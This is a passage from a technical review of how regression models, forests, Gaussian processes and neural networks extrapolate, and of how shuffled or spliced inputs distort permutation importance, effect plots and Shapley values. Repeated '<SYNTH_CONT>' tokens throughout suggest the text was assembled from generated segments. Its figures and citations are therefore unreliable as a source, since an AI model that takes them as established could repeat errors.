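provided that this is no more than $\tfrac12\sqrt N$. Here $\rho > 1$ describes how smooth the function is and $Q$ limits its size. With $Q = 1$ and $\rho = 2$, measurements accurate to 0.01 justify degree 6, and measurements accurate to a millionth justify degree 19.

Demanet and Townsend also prove that no other method, polynomial or not, can do meaningfully better on all such functions when there are enough points. Some functions stay within $\varepsilon$ of zero throughout the interval but grow outside it as fast as the error bound allows, so no method can tell them from zero using the measurements. In the example with $\rho = 2$, the error at $x = 1.1$ shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{0.36}$, so measurements a hundred times as accurate would reduce it only about fivefold.

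Fusion researchers also have to choose how complex a formula to use when they predict how long a planned reactor will hold its energy (its confinement time). *Revisiting confinement scalings and fusion performance with a perspective optimized for extrapolation* (2026) compares formulas with one to nine variables, such as plasma current, machine size and heating power. One test predicted each machine's confinement times from those of earlier machines. The error was lowest with three variables and rose sharply beyond that, although the fit to the whole database kept improving, from an $R^2$ of 0.935 with three variables to 0.957 with nine. Formulas with one or two variables also did badly. A second test fitted the formulas to records with short confinement times and predicted records with long ones. Formulas with three or more variables were all fairly stable in this test, so the harm from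 extra complexity depended on the kind of extrapolation.

### Linear models

A linear model fitted by least squares extrapolates well if the true relation is linear. Its predictions at $x$ have variance of about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + D^2\big),$$

where $D$ is again the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the data. At a correlation of 0.9, the rise in $D^2$ that shuffling causes, from 2 to about 10.5 on average, roughly quadruples the variance. With a few thousand rows it is still small. Hooker and Mentch prove that the expected permutation importance of a feature in such a model, summed over the rows, is

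$$2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2,$$

which depends on the fitted coefficient and the spread of the feature but not on its correlation with other features.

A linear model's fit to the data doesn't show whether the relation stays linear where there is no data. In two simulated examples by Pfister and Bühlmann, linear regressions fit about equally well, with typical errors of 0.31 and 0.30. The true relation is linear only in the first example, so only that regression extrapolates correctly.

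Linear models also fail when features determine each other exactly. Suppose the outcome equals $x_1$ and every row has $x_1 = x_2$. The coefficients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, −99) all fit perfectly, but at the input (0.9, 0.1) they predict 0.9, 0.1 and 80.1. *Engression* (2023) measures the extrapolation uncertainty of a class of functions by the largest disagreement between members that agree wherever there are data. For linear functions this is zero if the data vary in every direction, but here it is infinite.

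Regularisation can prevent these extreme predictions. Ridge regression adds a small penalty on the sum of squared coefficients, which here gives coefficients very close to (0.5, 0.5). The prediction at (0.9, 0.1) becomes 0.5, which is still wrong, but the error anywhere on the unit square is at most about 0.5. The penalty removes the variance but leaves a bias, and the model now depends on $x_2$, which has no effect on the outcome.

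### Forests

A regression tree divides the input space into boxes, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each leaf. *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different from Unsupervised?* (2025) expresses both forests and nearest-neighbour methods as averages of training outcomes. A forest's prediction therefore lies between the lowest and highest outcomes in the training data, whatever the input and however deep the trees, so greater flexibility cannot produce the very large errors that a polynomial can make.

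Predicting a constant outside the training data can itself cause errors. *Progression* (2024) trains several methods on 1,000 simulated rows and tests them well beyond the range of the data. In its comparison on additive models, the ordinary random forest did worst in every scenario because it predicts a constant outside the data. A local linear forest, which fits straight lines instead of averages, did better. The paper also uses quadratic and cubic relations to show the limits of extrapolating with straight lines.

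Shuffling keeps each feature within its range in the data, so the forest's constant prediction beyond that range matters less than which rows the forest averages. In the earlier five-row table, where the outcome is $2x_1 + x_2$, a fully grown tree that splits only on $x_1$ puts the input (5, 1) in a leaf with row 5 and predicts 15. A tree that splits only on $x_2$ puts it with row 1 and predicts 3. A forest with equal numbers of both would predict 9, but the correct value is 11.

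Hooker and Mentch demonstrate this with an outcome that depends on only one of two features, $y = x_1 + \varepsilon$. They draw 200 rows from the copula pair with correlation 0.9, add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, fit a random forest and repeat the procedure 100 times. On a plot with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis, the contours of a correct model would be vertical lines, because $x_2$ has no effect. The forests' average contours are close to vertical inside the convex hull of the data but become more diagonal outside it, which means that the predictions there depend on $x_2$.

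Hooker and Mentch's explanation uses potential nearest neighbours, the training rows that could share a leaf with a given input. Leaves are rectangles containing few rows, so a row qualifies only if some rectangle can contain both it and the input without including many others. If the data surround the input, only nearby rows qualify. The input (0.9, 0.1) is in the empty bottom right corner, so a rectangle containing it can extend left along the bottom edge to rows near (0.1, 0.1), or up the right-hand edge to rows near (0.9, 0.9). In their illustration, almost any row is a potential nearest neighbour of an input in this corner.

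Trees whose leaves extend up the right-hand edge predict about 0.9, which is correct, and trees whose leaves extend along the bottom edge predict about 0.1. The second group exists because $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$ and so predicts $y$ well on real rows. A random forest also considers only a random selection of features at each split, so many splits have to use $x_2$.

If a quarter of the trees reach along the bottom edge, the forest predicts 0.7 at (0.9, 0.1). Shuffling $x_2$ could move a row from (0.9, 0.9) to this point, which would lower the prediction by 0.2 although the expected outcome is the same. The squared change is 0.04, or 16 times the variance of the noise, and would make $x_2$ look important under permutation importance.

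Hooker and Mentch also trained 100 neural networks, each with one hidden layer of 20 nodes, on data of the same kind. The standard deviation between the networks' predictions was much larger away from the data. Hooker and Mentch suspect an effect like the oscillation of high-degree polynomials outside the range of their data. Averaging many networks would cancel much of this variation, but averaging many forests would not remove their shared bias. An analyst usually explains only one network, however, so the importance score depends partly on that network's random initialization. In a larger simulation with ten features, both kinds of model overstated the importance of the two correlated features.

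Goldstein and colleagues use ICE curves to see what a particular model predicts in a region with no training data, because knowing the algorithm may give little idea of those predictions. They demonstrate the method on a random forest whose training data have such a gap.

### Gaussian processes and wide networks

A Gaussian process is a regression method that starts from a prior guess $m(x)$, often a constant, and a kernel $k(x,x')$, which specifies how strongly the outcomes at two inputs should resemble each other. Its prediction is

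$$\hat f(x) = m(x) + k(x,X)\,\big(K+\sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}\big(y - m(X)\big),$$

where $X$ and $y$ are the training inputs and outcomes and $K$ contains the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. With the popular squared exponential kernel, $k$ shrinks quickly with distance. If there is a single noiseless observation, the prediction three length scales away has moved from the prior guess towards the observed outcome by only about 1% of the difference. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) relies on this return to the prior, along with the growing uncertainty that accompanies it, to replace the flat predictions of ordinary trees.

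Gaussian processes can be flexible and still extrapolate reasonably well. *Prediction of High-Performance Computing Input/Output Variability and Its Application to Optimization* (2020) tested several methods on 585 points outside the convex hull of the training inputs, and one variant of the Gaussian process had the lowest error on every measure. Models of the logarithm of the outcome tended to produce "nonsensically large errors", because an error of 3 on the log scale is a factor of 20 on the original scale.

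The formula is also relevant to neural networks. In the limit of infinite width, the average prediction of a network trained to convergence by gradient descent equals that of a Gaussian process with the neural tangent kernel. This kernel depends on the network's architecture, and for many architectures it does not shrink with distance.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, used this connection to study networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They proved that the output of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along any direction away from the origin. In their experiments, linear regressions fitted to the predictions outside the training range always had an $R^2$ above 0.99. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but could extrapolate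 linear ones.

Even for linear functions, the networks extrapolated well only when the training data extended in every direction from the origin. They did much worse when one feature was constant in training or when some features took values of only one sign. Xu and colleagues link this to spurious correlations. In their example, camels appear only in deserts in the training images, so some combinations of features are missing and the network may extrapolate wrongly to a camel elsewhere.

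They also tested networks whose units square their inputs. Two-layer versions, which are polynomials of degree 2, extrapolated a quadratic function well. Four-layer versions did not, since the extra layers raise the degree to as much as 8. At $x = 1.5$, the Chebyshev factor is 3.5 for degree 2 and about 1,100 for degree 8, so the deeper network has much more room for error.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that including a single layer normalisation layer anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its average prediction within a finite bound for every input, although the bound may be far above what the network actually reaches. Layer normalisation rescales the values inside a network to a standard size, and current language models use some form of it throughout. Without it, some training sets make the average prediction of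 an infinitely wide network grow without limit.

They confirmed the pattern in small networks with two layers of 128 units. Outside the training range, the ordinary networks continued the local trend, while the predictions of the normalised ones soon levelled off. Levelling off is wrong for one of the test functions, a straight line, so a limit on predictions does not ensure accuracy, although it prevents absurd values. The guarantee of a limit also depends on how training proceeds, because other parameter settings with the same minimal training loss can still give arbitrarily large predictions.

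These theorems are about inputs far from the origin, which shuffling does not usually produce. For two standard normals, the average squared distance from the origin is 2 both before and after shuffling, whatever their correlation. Shuffling changes only the direction, from along the band of data to across it. The theorems apply more directly to a PDP that sets a feature to an extreme value, or to an input with a brightness that no training image had.

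### Networks that return to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found much more orderly behaviour in networks for images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, the predictions tended to move towards the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{c}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(c, y_i).$$

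The constant prediction that minimizes training loss is the average training outcome for squared error, and the share of each class in the training data for a classifier. One study tested networks on eight datasets with shifts such as added noise, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews from different sources. It measured how unusual a set of inputs was by training a small model to distinguish it from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the networks' predictions were to the constant.

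The cause appears to be in the later layers, where the weights respond mainly to a few directions that are common among training inputs. Unusual inputs produce signals with smaller components in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output. Kang and colleagues found that the constant terms alone produce an output close to $f^*_{\text{constant}}$. Some networks in the study predicted a variance as well as a mean, and their predicted variance rose with the shift, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

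This is good evidence that a large network need not behave erratically off the data. However, Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network. The shifts they tested also differ from a shuffled column or a digit made from two images. And a return to the constant could still distort an explanation. If replacing any large part of an image moves a confident prediction back towards the class average, the fall in confidence may reflect the strangeness of the new image more than the importance of the replaced part.

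Recent models for tables give mixed results. *TabPFN* (2025) examines a pretrained transformer of that name, which takes a whole training table as input and predicts the outcomes of new rows. Without tuning, it sometimes outperformed specialised methods for shifted input distributions. The paper partly explains this by showing that the model, though flexible, can adapt to both simple parametric relations and irregular ones.

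*TabularMath* (2026) tests newer versions on tables generated by programs from school mathematics problems, so the correct answer is known even outside the training range. With 128 training rows, TabPFN 2.5 gave the exact rounded answer for 39.5% of randomly held-out rows and 7.8% of rows outside the range. With more training rows of the same kind, the first figure rose to 62.0% but the second only to 8.2%.

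The newer version was much better at following the general trend. Its median $R^2$ outside the range was 0.76, compared with −1.34 for version 2. A negative $R^2$ means the predictions were worse than always predicting the average of the test outcomes. PySR, a program that searches for explicit formulas, solved most of the problem families when given the relevant variables. A method that finds the right formula can extrapolate exactly, even if it chooses from a very large set of formulas.

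### Bounds from an assumption about derivatives

Pfister and Bühlmann replace the single prediction with a range. They assume that the derivatives of the true relation $g$, in every direction, are no more extreme outside the data than inside. An analyst can apply this to first derivatives, which are slopes, or to higher ones. If $g$ has slopes between $a$ and $b$ on the data and $x_0$ is a point in the data to the left of $x$, then

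$$g(x_0) + a\,(x-x_0) \;\le\; g(x) \;\le\; g(x_0) + b\,(x-x_0).$$

Every point $x_0$ in the data gives such a range, and the true value must lie in all of them. The final bounds are the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

For example, let $g(x) = x^2$ and suppose the data cover the interval from 0 to 1, where the slope runs from 0 to 2. At $x = 1.5$ the bounds are 1 and 2. The true value, 2.25, is outside them because the slope keeps rising beyond the data, which violates the assumption. The second derivative satisfies the assumption, since it is 2 everywhere. The corresponding bounds use the value and slope at $x_0 = 1$, and both equal the true value, $1 + 2(0.5) + \tfrac12\cdot 2\,(0.5)^2 = 2.25$.

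If the assumption holds, the midpoint of the bounds is the prediction with the smallest worst-case squared error. The distance between the bounds also measures how much extrapolation an input requires. Pfister and Bühlmann divide it by the standard deviation of the noise to obtain a score,

$$S(x) = \frac{B^{\text{up}}(x) - B^{\text{lo}}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(X))^2\big]}}.$$

A score of 0 means that the data and the assumption together determine the answer. A score above 1 means that the uncertainty from extrapolation is larger than the noise, and they advise caution with any single prediction in that case. Computing the score doesn't require deciding where the data end.

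An input can be far from every training row and still have a score of 0. In Hooker and Mentch's experiment, the true relation is $g(x) = x_1$, whose slope in any given direction is the same everywhere. The two bounds at (0.9, 0.1) therefore both equal 0.9, the true value, which the forests predicted wrongly. This assumes perfect knowledge of $g$ on the data. An analyst would have to estimate the slopes from 200 noisy rows in a narrow band, and errors in the slope across the band would widen the bounds in the corners.

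The bounds also rest on an assumption that the data cannot confirm, which Pfister and Bühlmann describe as nothing unexpected happening to the derivatives outside the observed range. If the true relation jumps at a threshold in the empty corner, the slopes on the data could all look ordinary and the bounds would miss the jump. The assumption is much weaker than assuming a straight line, and it makes explicit a judgement that is left to the details of the algorithm in a forest or a neural network.

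## Errors in permutation importance and effect plots

A random forest or neural network can be accurate on real rows but make errors on rows with shuffled values. Testing whether these errors change an importance ranking requires knowing the correct ranking, which is rarely possible with real data, so Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a formula they chose. A later version of their paper, with Zhou as third author, is titled *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.

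### Ten features with known effects

The outcome in the simulation is

$$y = x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Every feature is uniform between 0 and 1. All are independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, which follow the Gaussian copula of the earlier sections with a correlation parameter of 0 or 0.9. For each setting, Hooker and Mentch drew 2,000 rows, fitted a random forest, a linear regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 nodes, and ranked the features by permutation importance. They averaged the ranks over 50 simulations.

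A model that had learned the formula exactly would give these scores at either correlation:

| Feature | Coefficient | Permutation importance | Rank (10 = most important) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_{10}$ | 1.5 | 0.375 | 10 |
| $x_9$ | 1.2 | 0.240 | 9 |
| $x_1$ to $x_5$ | 1 | 0.167 | 4 to 8, tied |
| $x_8$ | 0.8 | 0.107 | 3 |
| $x_7$ | 0.5 | 0.042 | 2 |
| $x_6$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When all features were independent, all three kinds of model reproduced this order, including the ties. At a correlation of 0.9, only the linear regression still did. The forest and the network ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient as $x_1$ and $x_2$, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one.

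Ranks can exaggerate small differences. Scores only 1% too high would put $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the top two of the five tied places. But to overtake $x_9$, their scores have to rise by 44% relative to its score, so the distortion was often substantial. The result for networks may depend on how they are trained. In a 2026 rerun by Borgonovo and colleagues, the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ rose for the forest, but for the network they stayed close to their values under independence.

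Hooker and Mentch also lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, then varied the correlation and the number of rows (from 100 to 5,000). These two features should tie with $x_8$ for places 3 to 5, an average rank of 4. In small samples, any correlation made them look more important than $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. Adding rows eliminated this error at low correlations but only reduced it at high ones, where the average rank never fell below 5.

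The number of rows in the corners probably explains the difference. At a correlation of 0.25, about 190 of 5,000 rows have $x_1$ in its lowest quarter and $x_2$ in its highest, enough for a forest to learn what happens there. At 0.9, the expected number of such rows is one third.

### Why the linear model keeps the right order

Hooker and Mentch's Theorem 1 is the previous section's formula for the expected importance in a least-squares linear model, $2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2$, in which no other feature appears. The proof starts from the change in one row's squared error:

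$$\big(y_i-f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)^2-\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2 = \big(f(x_i)-f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)^2+2\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\big(f(x_i)-f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big).$$

The last term averages to zero over rows and shuffles, because the residuals of a least-squares fit sum to zero and are uncorrelated with every feature. In the term before it, the prediction changes by $\hat\beta_j$ times the difference between the old and new values of the feature. The squares of those differences add up to $2\sum_i(x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2$ on average, which gives the formula. In the first section's example, the coefficient of $x_1$ is 2 and the sum of squares is 10, which gives the total of 80 shown in the five-row table.

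The theorem also covers the plots. For a linear model, the PDP and all ICE curves are straight lines with slope $\hat\beta_j$.

The true relation doesn't have to be linear for the scores to be unaffected by correlation. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, proved that if the outcome is a sum of separate functions of each feature plus noise, and the model has learned those functions exactly, then

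$$I(X_j) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}\big[f_j(X_j)\big],$$

however curved the functions are and however strongly the features depend on each other. The result does need the effects to be additive. If the outcome is the product of two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, the importance of each is $2(1+\rho^2)$, so correlation raises the score even of a perfect model.

For additive relations, shuffling correlated features does not distort permutation importance if the model's formula also holds in regions without data. The simulation with independent features suggests that flexible models alone do not distort it either. Hooker and Mentch conclude that permutation importance is misleading when a flexible model is combined with correlated features, a combination that is very common in practice.

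Linear models are not entirely safe. Chance gives a feature with no effect a small non-zero coefficient, and *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that if the feature is correlated with others, its importance does not vanish as the test set grows. When it has correlation $\rho$ with one other feature, the average score over possible training sets of $n$ rows is approximately

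$$\frac{2\rho^2\sigma^2}{n\,(1-\rho^2)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. In a setting like the ten-feature simulation, with a correlation of 0.9, this is about 0.00004, far too small to affect the ranking. But a significance test with enough test rows would still report the feature as important.

### Where the extra importance comes from

Hooker and Mentch acknowledge that forests' averaging of distant rows in empty corners cannot fully explain the ten-feature result, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have equal effects and both rise in importance. Their second explanation is that correlation strengthens the two features' joint signal. Together, the features account for a variance of 0.167 in the outcome when they are independent and about 0.315 when their correlation is 0.9. The forest therefore splits on them more often, which makes it flatten the relation less near the ends of the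 range.

This second effect has little to do with empty regions. A forest that flattens the effects of $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ gives them scores that are too low, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ would move up the ranking even if their own scores were correct. The ten-feature simulation therefore doesn't isolate the effect of extrapolation in forests. The simulation with $y = x_1 + \varepsilon$ is better evidence of that effect because $y$ doesn't depend on $x_2$.

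Scoring each tree separately, as the original out-of-bag measure does, can add to the inflation. Suppose half of the trees use only $x_1$ and the other half only $x_2$, each with twice the correct slope because the two features rise together. Shuffling $x_1$ changes the first half's predictions by twice the correct amount and leaves the second half's unchanged. The forest's average prediction changes by the correct amount, but the squared change, averaged over trees, is twice what it should be. This may partly explain why the out-of-bag scores were especially inflated in Hooker and Mentch's small samples.

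Researchers had known about the bias for more than a decade and had explained it without mentioning extrapolation. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) simulated an outcome from twelve normally distributed features. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with each other and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The other eight were independent. Four of these had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the remaining four had no effect. The permutation scores of the correlated features were far too high.

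Strobl and colleagues identify two causes. One is that a tree's first split considers each feature on its own, so a feature with no effect can look useful if it is correlated with influential ones. In this simulation, $x_4$ has a coefficient of 0 but a correlation of 0.79 with the outcome, whereas $x_5$ has a coefficient of −5 but a correlation of only −0.36. The algorithm chose $x_4$ for the first split more often than $x_5$ unless it picked the splitting feature completely at random.

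The other cause is that shuffling breaks a feature's link with the other features as well as with the outcome. Strobl and colleagues treat the score as a test of whether the feature is independent of both, so a positive score may only mean that the feature is correlated with other features. Theorem 1 shows that this explanation is incomplete. If a linear model gives a feature a coefficient of zero, the feature's score is zero at any correlation, because shuffling a feature the model ignores does not change its predictions. Breaking the link between features affects the score only through the model's predictions for the new combinations, a point that Hooker and Mentch add.

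Other studies found that correlation lowers importance. The disagreement comes largely from what the researchers held constant. Gregorutti and colleagues fixed each feature's correlation with the outcome at $\tau_0$ and varied the correlation $c$ among $p$ features. The coefficients then have to shrink as $c$ rises, and the importance of each feature is

$$I(X_j) = 2\left(\frac{\tau_0}{1-c+pc}\right)^2.$$

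With $\tau_0 = 0.7$ and $c = 0.5$, this falls from 0.44 for two features to 0.001 for 62. Strobl and colleagues, and Hooker and Mentch, fixed the coefficients instead, so a feature's correlation with the outcome rises with its correlation with the other features.

Gregorutti and colleagues also report that the scores of real forests followed their formula closely. This seems to contradict the inflation, but these tests had no independent features for comparison. In another of their examples, which included independent features, the forest correctly ranked two correlated features below four independent ones. However, the independent features in that example are 2.7 times as important as the correlated ones according to the formula, so even an inflation large enough to lift $x_1$ above $x_9$ in Hooker and Mentch's simulation might not have changed the order.

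### A defence of the higher scores

Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, repeated the twelve-feature simulation with 2,000 rows and 500 replications. They confirmed that correlated features get higher scores when the features affect the outcome. When they set every coefficient to zero, the scores of correlated features were inflated by only about 0.014. Extrapolation would produce the same pattern. If the outcome is unrelated to the features, a forest predicts much the same value at both ends of the data, so it matters little which end a tree uses to predict a point in an empty corner.

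Nicodemus and colleagues question whether the higher scores are a bias. Their scores fell between what a regression on one feature at a time would suggest and what a regression on all twelve would. For $x_4$, the coefficient is 10.8 in the single-feature regression and 0 in the full one. A geneticist searching the genome for the cause of a disease might prefer the single-feature result. Neighbouring genetic markers are correlated because they are physically close, so a high score for a marker with no effect of its own can still point to the right region. The letter *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* likewise calls high scores for such features "not outright wrong", though not what users of regression models might expect.

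This is a good defence of permutation importance for screening, where a scientist will investigate the selected region anyway, but a weaker one if the analyst wants to know how much each feature contributes. In the same simulation, the scores of $x_3$ and $x_4$ fell relative to those of the most influential features when each split could choose among eight features instead of three. The size of these scores therefore depends partly on an algorithm setting unrelated to the genes.

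Even the small inflation in importance among irrelevant features can cause errors in automatic selection. The selection program Boruta compares each feature's importance with that of shuffled copies. Shuffling removes the correlations, so the copies have an average importance of zero, while correlated originals score slightly higher. *ShadowVIMP* tested this on a version of the twelve-feature simulation in which the correlated features were irrelevant, and Boruta wrongly selected them up to 37% of the time.

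### Plots outside the supported range

Hooker and Mentch drew ICE curves for the ten-feature models at 11 points where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, so each curve starts from a row with plenty of data nearby. Changing $x_1$ alone moves the row out of the band where the data lie. At a correlation of 0.9, the networks' curves diverged considerably from the true straight lines, even after averaging over 50 simulations. The PDPs also varied more from one network to the next than they did with independent features.

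The errors are easier to see in the smaller simulation, where $y = x_1 + \varepsilon$. The ICE curves followed the true relation reasonably well inside the region covered by the data. Outside it, the networks' curves varied widely, while the forests' curves had a consistent bias. The correct ICE curve for $x_2$ is flat, but in the previous section's example the forest's curve for the row (0.9, 0.9) falls to 0.7 at (0.9, 0.1). By the same reasoning, the curve for the row (0.1, 0.1) rises to 0.3 at (0.1, 0.9). Both curves increase with $x_2$, so the PDP, which averages such curves, slopes upwards and $x_2$ appears to have an effect.

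Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing each ICE curve solid only where the data support it and dashed or dotted elsewhere. In their plots, the solid part covers two standard deviations on either side of the expected value, on the normal scale of the copula. When $x_2$ is 0.1, the solid part for $x_1$ runs from about 0.02 to 0.39, and when $x_2$ is 0.9, it runs from 0.61 to 0.98. A reader can see that well over half of either curve is extrapolation. For real data, the analyst would first have to estimate the range of plausible values, which requires a model of how the features depend on each other.

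Averaging only the solid parts of the ICE curves would give a PDP without extrapolation, but Hooker and Mentch warn that this could be strongly misleading, because the average at each value of $x_1$ would cover different rows. Suppose the outcome equals $x_2$ and the model predicts it exactly, so that every ICE curve for $x_1$ is flat at the height of its row's $x_2$. At $x_1 = 0.1$, only rows with low values of $x_2$ have a solid line, and their average is 0.17. At $x_1 = 0.9$, the average is 0.83, so the plot would rise steeply even though $x_1$ has no effect.

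### Bike rentals and house prices

Hooker and Mentch tested their argument on a public dataset of hourly bike rentals. They trained a random forest to predict the logarithm of the number of rentals from 14 features. They ranked the features first by the usual out-of-bag permutation importance, and then by how much accuracy fell when they shuffled a feature and trained a new forest on the shuffled data. Many features had similar ranks on both measures, but temperature was among the important features by the first and quite unimportant by the second. An analyst who kept only the features with the highest out-of-bag scores might have chosen temperature over the year, and Hooker and Mentch note that this could harm later analysis.

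Nobody knows the true importance of temperature for bike rentals, so the comparison shows only that the two measures disagree. Shuffling without refitting measures how much this forest relies on temperature, whereas refitting measures how well a forest could do without it. The public dataset also contains a "feels-like" temperature that nearly duplicates the measured one. If it was among the 14 features, a new forest could use it instead and predict almost as well, while the original forest might still rely heavily on the measured temperature, in which case both ranks would be correct.

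A low score after refitting therefore does not prove that a feature has little effect. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated what $x_1$ adds beyond the other features in the ten-feature simulation. At a correlation of 0.9, its importance was 0.033, below the 0.044 for $x_7$, although the coefficient of $x_1$ is twice as large.

A different bias may also have favored temperature. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) showed in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* that standard random forests tend to select features with many possible split points, which makes the permutation scores of those features less reliable. Temperature has many more possible split points than the year, which takes only two values in these data. The bike-sharing comparison cannot separate this bias from the effects of correlation or extrapolation.

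Sometimes importance scores are implausibly large. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with products of pairs of features to a classic dataset of house values in Boston, and it explained about 92% of the variance in the test data. Shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the mean squared error by about 220. The variance of the house values is 84, so predicting each value by picking another at random from the data would give a mean squared error of about 169. Many of the model's predictions for shuffled rows must therefore have been far outside the normal range of house values. Theorem 1 does not apply to this regression, because shuffling one feature also changes every product that contains it. Extrapolation affected the random forest's scores on the same data much less, probably because a forest cannot predict beyond the range of outcomes in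 its training data.

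## Shapley values and the dispute over unrealistic inputs

Suppose that two features are equal in every row, $x_1 = x_2$, and that both have mean 0. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ then make the same prediction on every real input. At (2, 2) each of them predicts 2, compared with an average prediction of 0, so Shapley values have 2 points to divide between the features. The marginal and conditional value functions divide them differently:

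| Model | Marginal values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Conditional values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| $10x_1 - 9x_2$ | 20 and −18 | 1 and 1 |

To see where the 20 comes from, suppose both features are 2 in half of the rows and −2 in the other half. When only $x_1$ is present, the marginal value function keeps $x_1 = 2$ and draws $x_2$ from a random row. The third model predicts 2 at (2, 2) and 38 at (2, −2), so the average is 20. When only $x_2$ is present, the model predicts 2 at (2, 2) and −38 at (−2, 2), so the average is −18. Adding $x_1$ therefore raises the value by 20 in either order, from 0 to 20 when it is added first and from −18 to 2 when it is added second.

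The conditional value function uses only real rows. If $x_1$ is 2, then $x_2$ must also be 2, so the expected prediction is 2 once either feature is present. The feature added first gets both points, so each feature averages 1 point over the two orders.

All three models have the same training loss. A ridge penalty would again give a model close to $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, for which both value functions give 1 and 1. The marginal explanation therefore depends on which of these equally well-fitting models the training algorithm selects.

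Some researchers consider this a defect because the explanation changes even though no prediction on real inputs does. Others reply that the three models are different functions and that an explanation should show the difference.

### Models that agree wherever there are data

Frye and colleagues, who favour conditional values, show that the example is a special case of something general. The data manifold here has the equation $x_1 - x_2 = 0$. Because the left side is zero on real rows, any multiple of it can go into the model without changing a real prediction. Starting from the model $x_1$, this gives a whole family:

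$$f_c(x) = x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2) = (1+c)\,x_1 - c\,x_2.$$

Setting $c$ to −1 gives the model $x_2$, and setting it to 9 gives $10x_1 - 9x_2$. The marginal values at (2, 2) are $2 + 2c$ and $-2c$, so for any two numbers that add up to 2, some model in the family has them as its marginal explanation. The conditional explanation is 1 and 1 for every model in the family.

With $d$ features and $k$ hidden variables, each of the $d-k$ equations can go into any of the model's $d$ inputs. Frye and colleagues conclude that the models that behave identically on the data form a family with $d(d-k)$ dimensions. The family has 3 dimensions for the table of building plots (length, width and area). It would have about 600,000 for handwritten digits of 784 pixels, if 16 hidden variables were enough to describe a digit.

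The models in such a family agree exactly only if the constraint is exact. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normals with a correlation of 0.9, the models $x_1$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ typically differ by about 4 on real rows, so a test set would easily distinguish them. But a flexible model could equal $x_1$ along the whole band of data and return anything in a corner that contains one real row in 15,000. The argument therefore still applies to forests and neural networks when the features are strongly but not perfectly dependent.

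Frye and colleagues found a case of this in US census data on 49,000 people. Two neural networks used 13 features to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000. They had the same test accuracy and agreed on 98.5% of cases. Averaged over the data, the marginal Shapley value for sex was zero for one network but not for the other. The conditional values of the two networks were similar.

Whether the zero is an error depends on what the reader wants to know. It correctly indicates that the network hardly reacts to the sex column, but it doesn't show that predictions are unrelated to sex, because other columns can carry the same information. Someone can also exploit a model's behaviour off the data to mislead an audit. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that conditional values are vulnerable to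 this too.

### Tests with outliers, abalone and drug use

To test explanations against a known right answer, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 rows of data with 20 features each. Each row has a hidden value of 0 or 1, and in 99% of rows all 20 features are noisy readings of it. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, identified the outliers with 100% accuracy. A row is an outlier because its first five features disagree with the other fifteen, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as correct only if those five features had the five largest Shapley values.

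A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at minimal noise, and two thirds were wrong when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.15. The conditional explanations had a far lower error rate throughout.

The marginal calculation goes wrong because splicing rows together itself creates outliers. Suppose a row's hidden value is 0 and the calculation keeps only features 6 to 12, which are all close to 0. It takes the other thirteen features from a random row, and about half of all rows have a hidden value of 1. If the random row is one of those, the spliced row has seven readings near 0 and thirteen near 1. The forest classifies it as an outlier, although none of the seven kept features was unusual. As a result, the first five features lose some of the credit that belongs to them.

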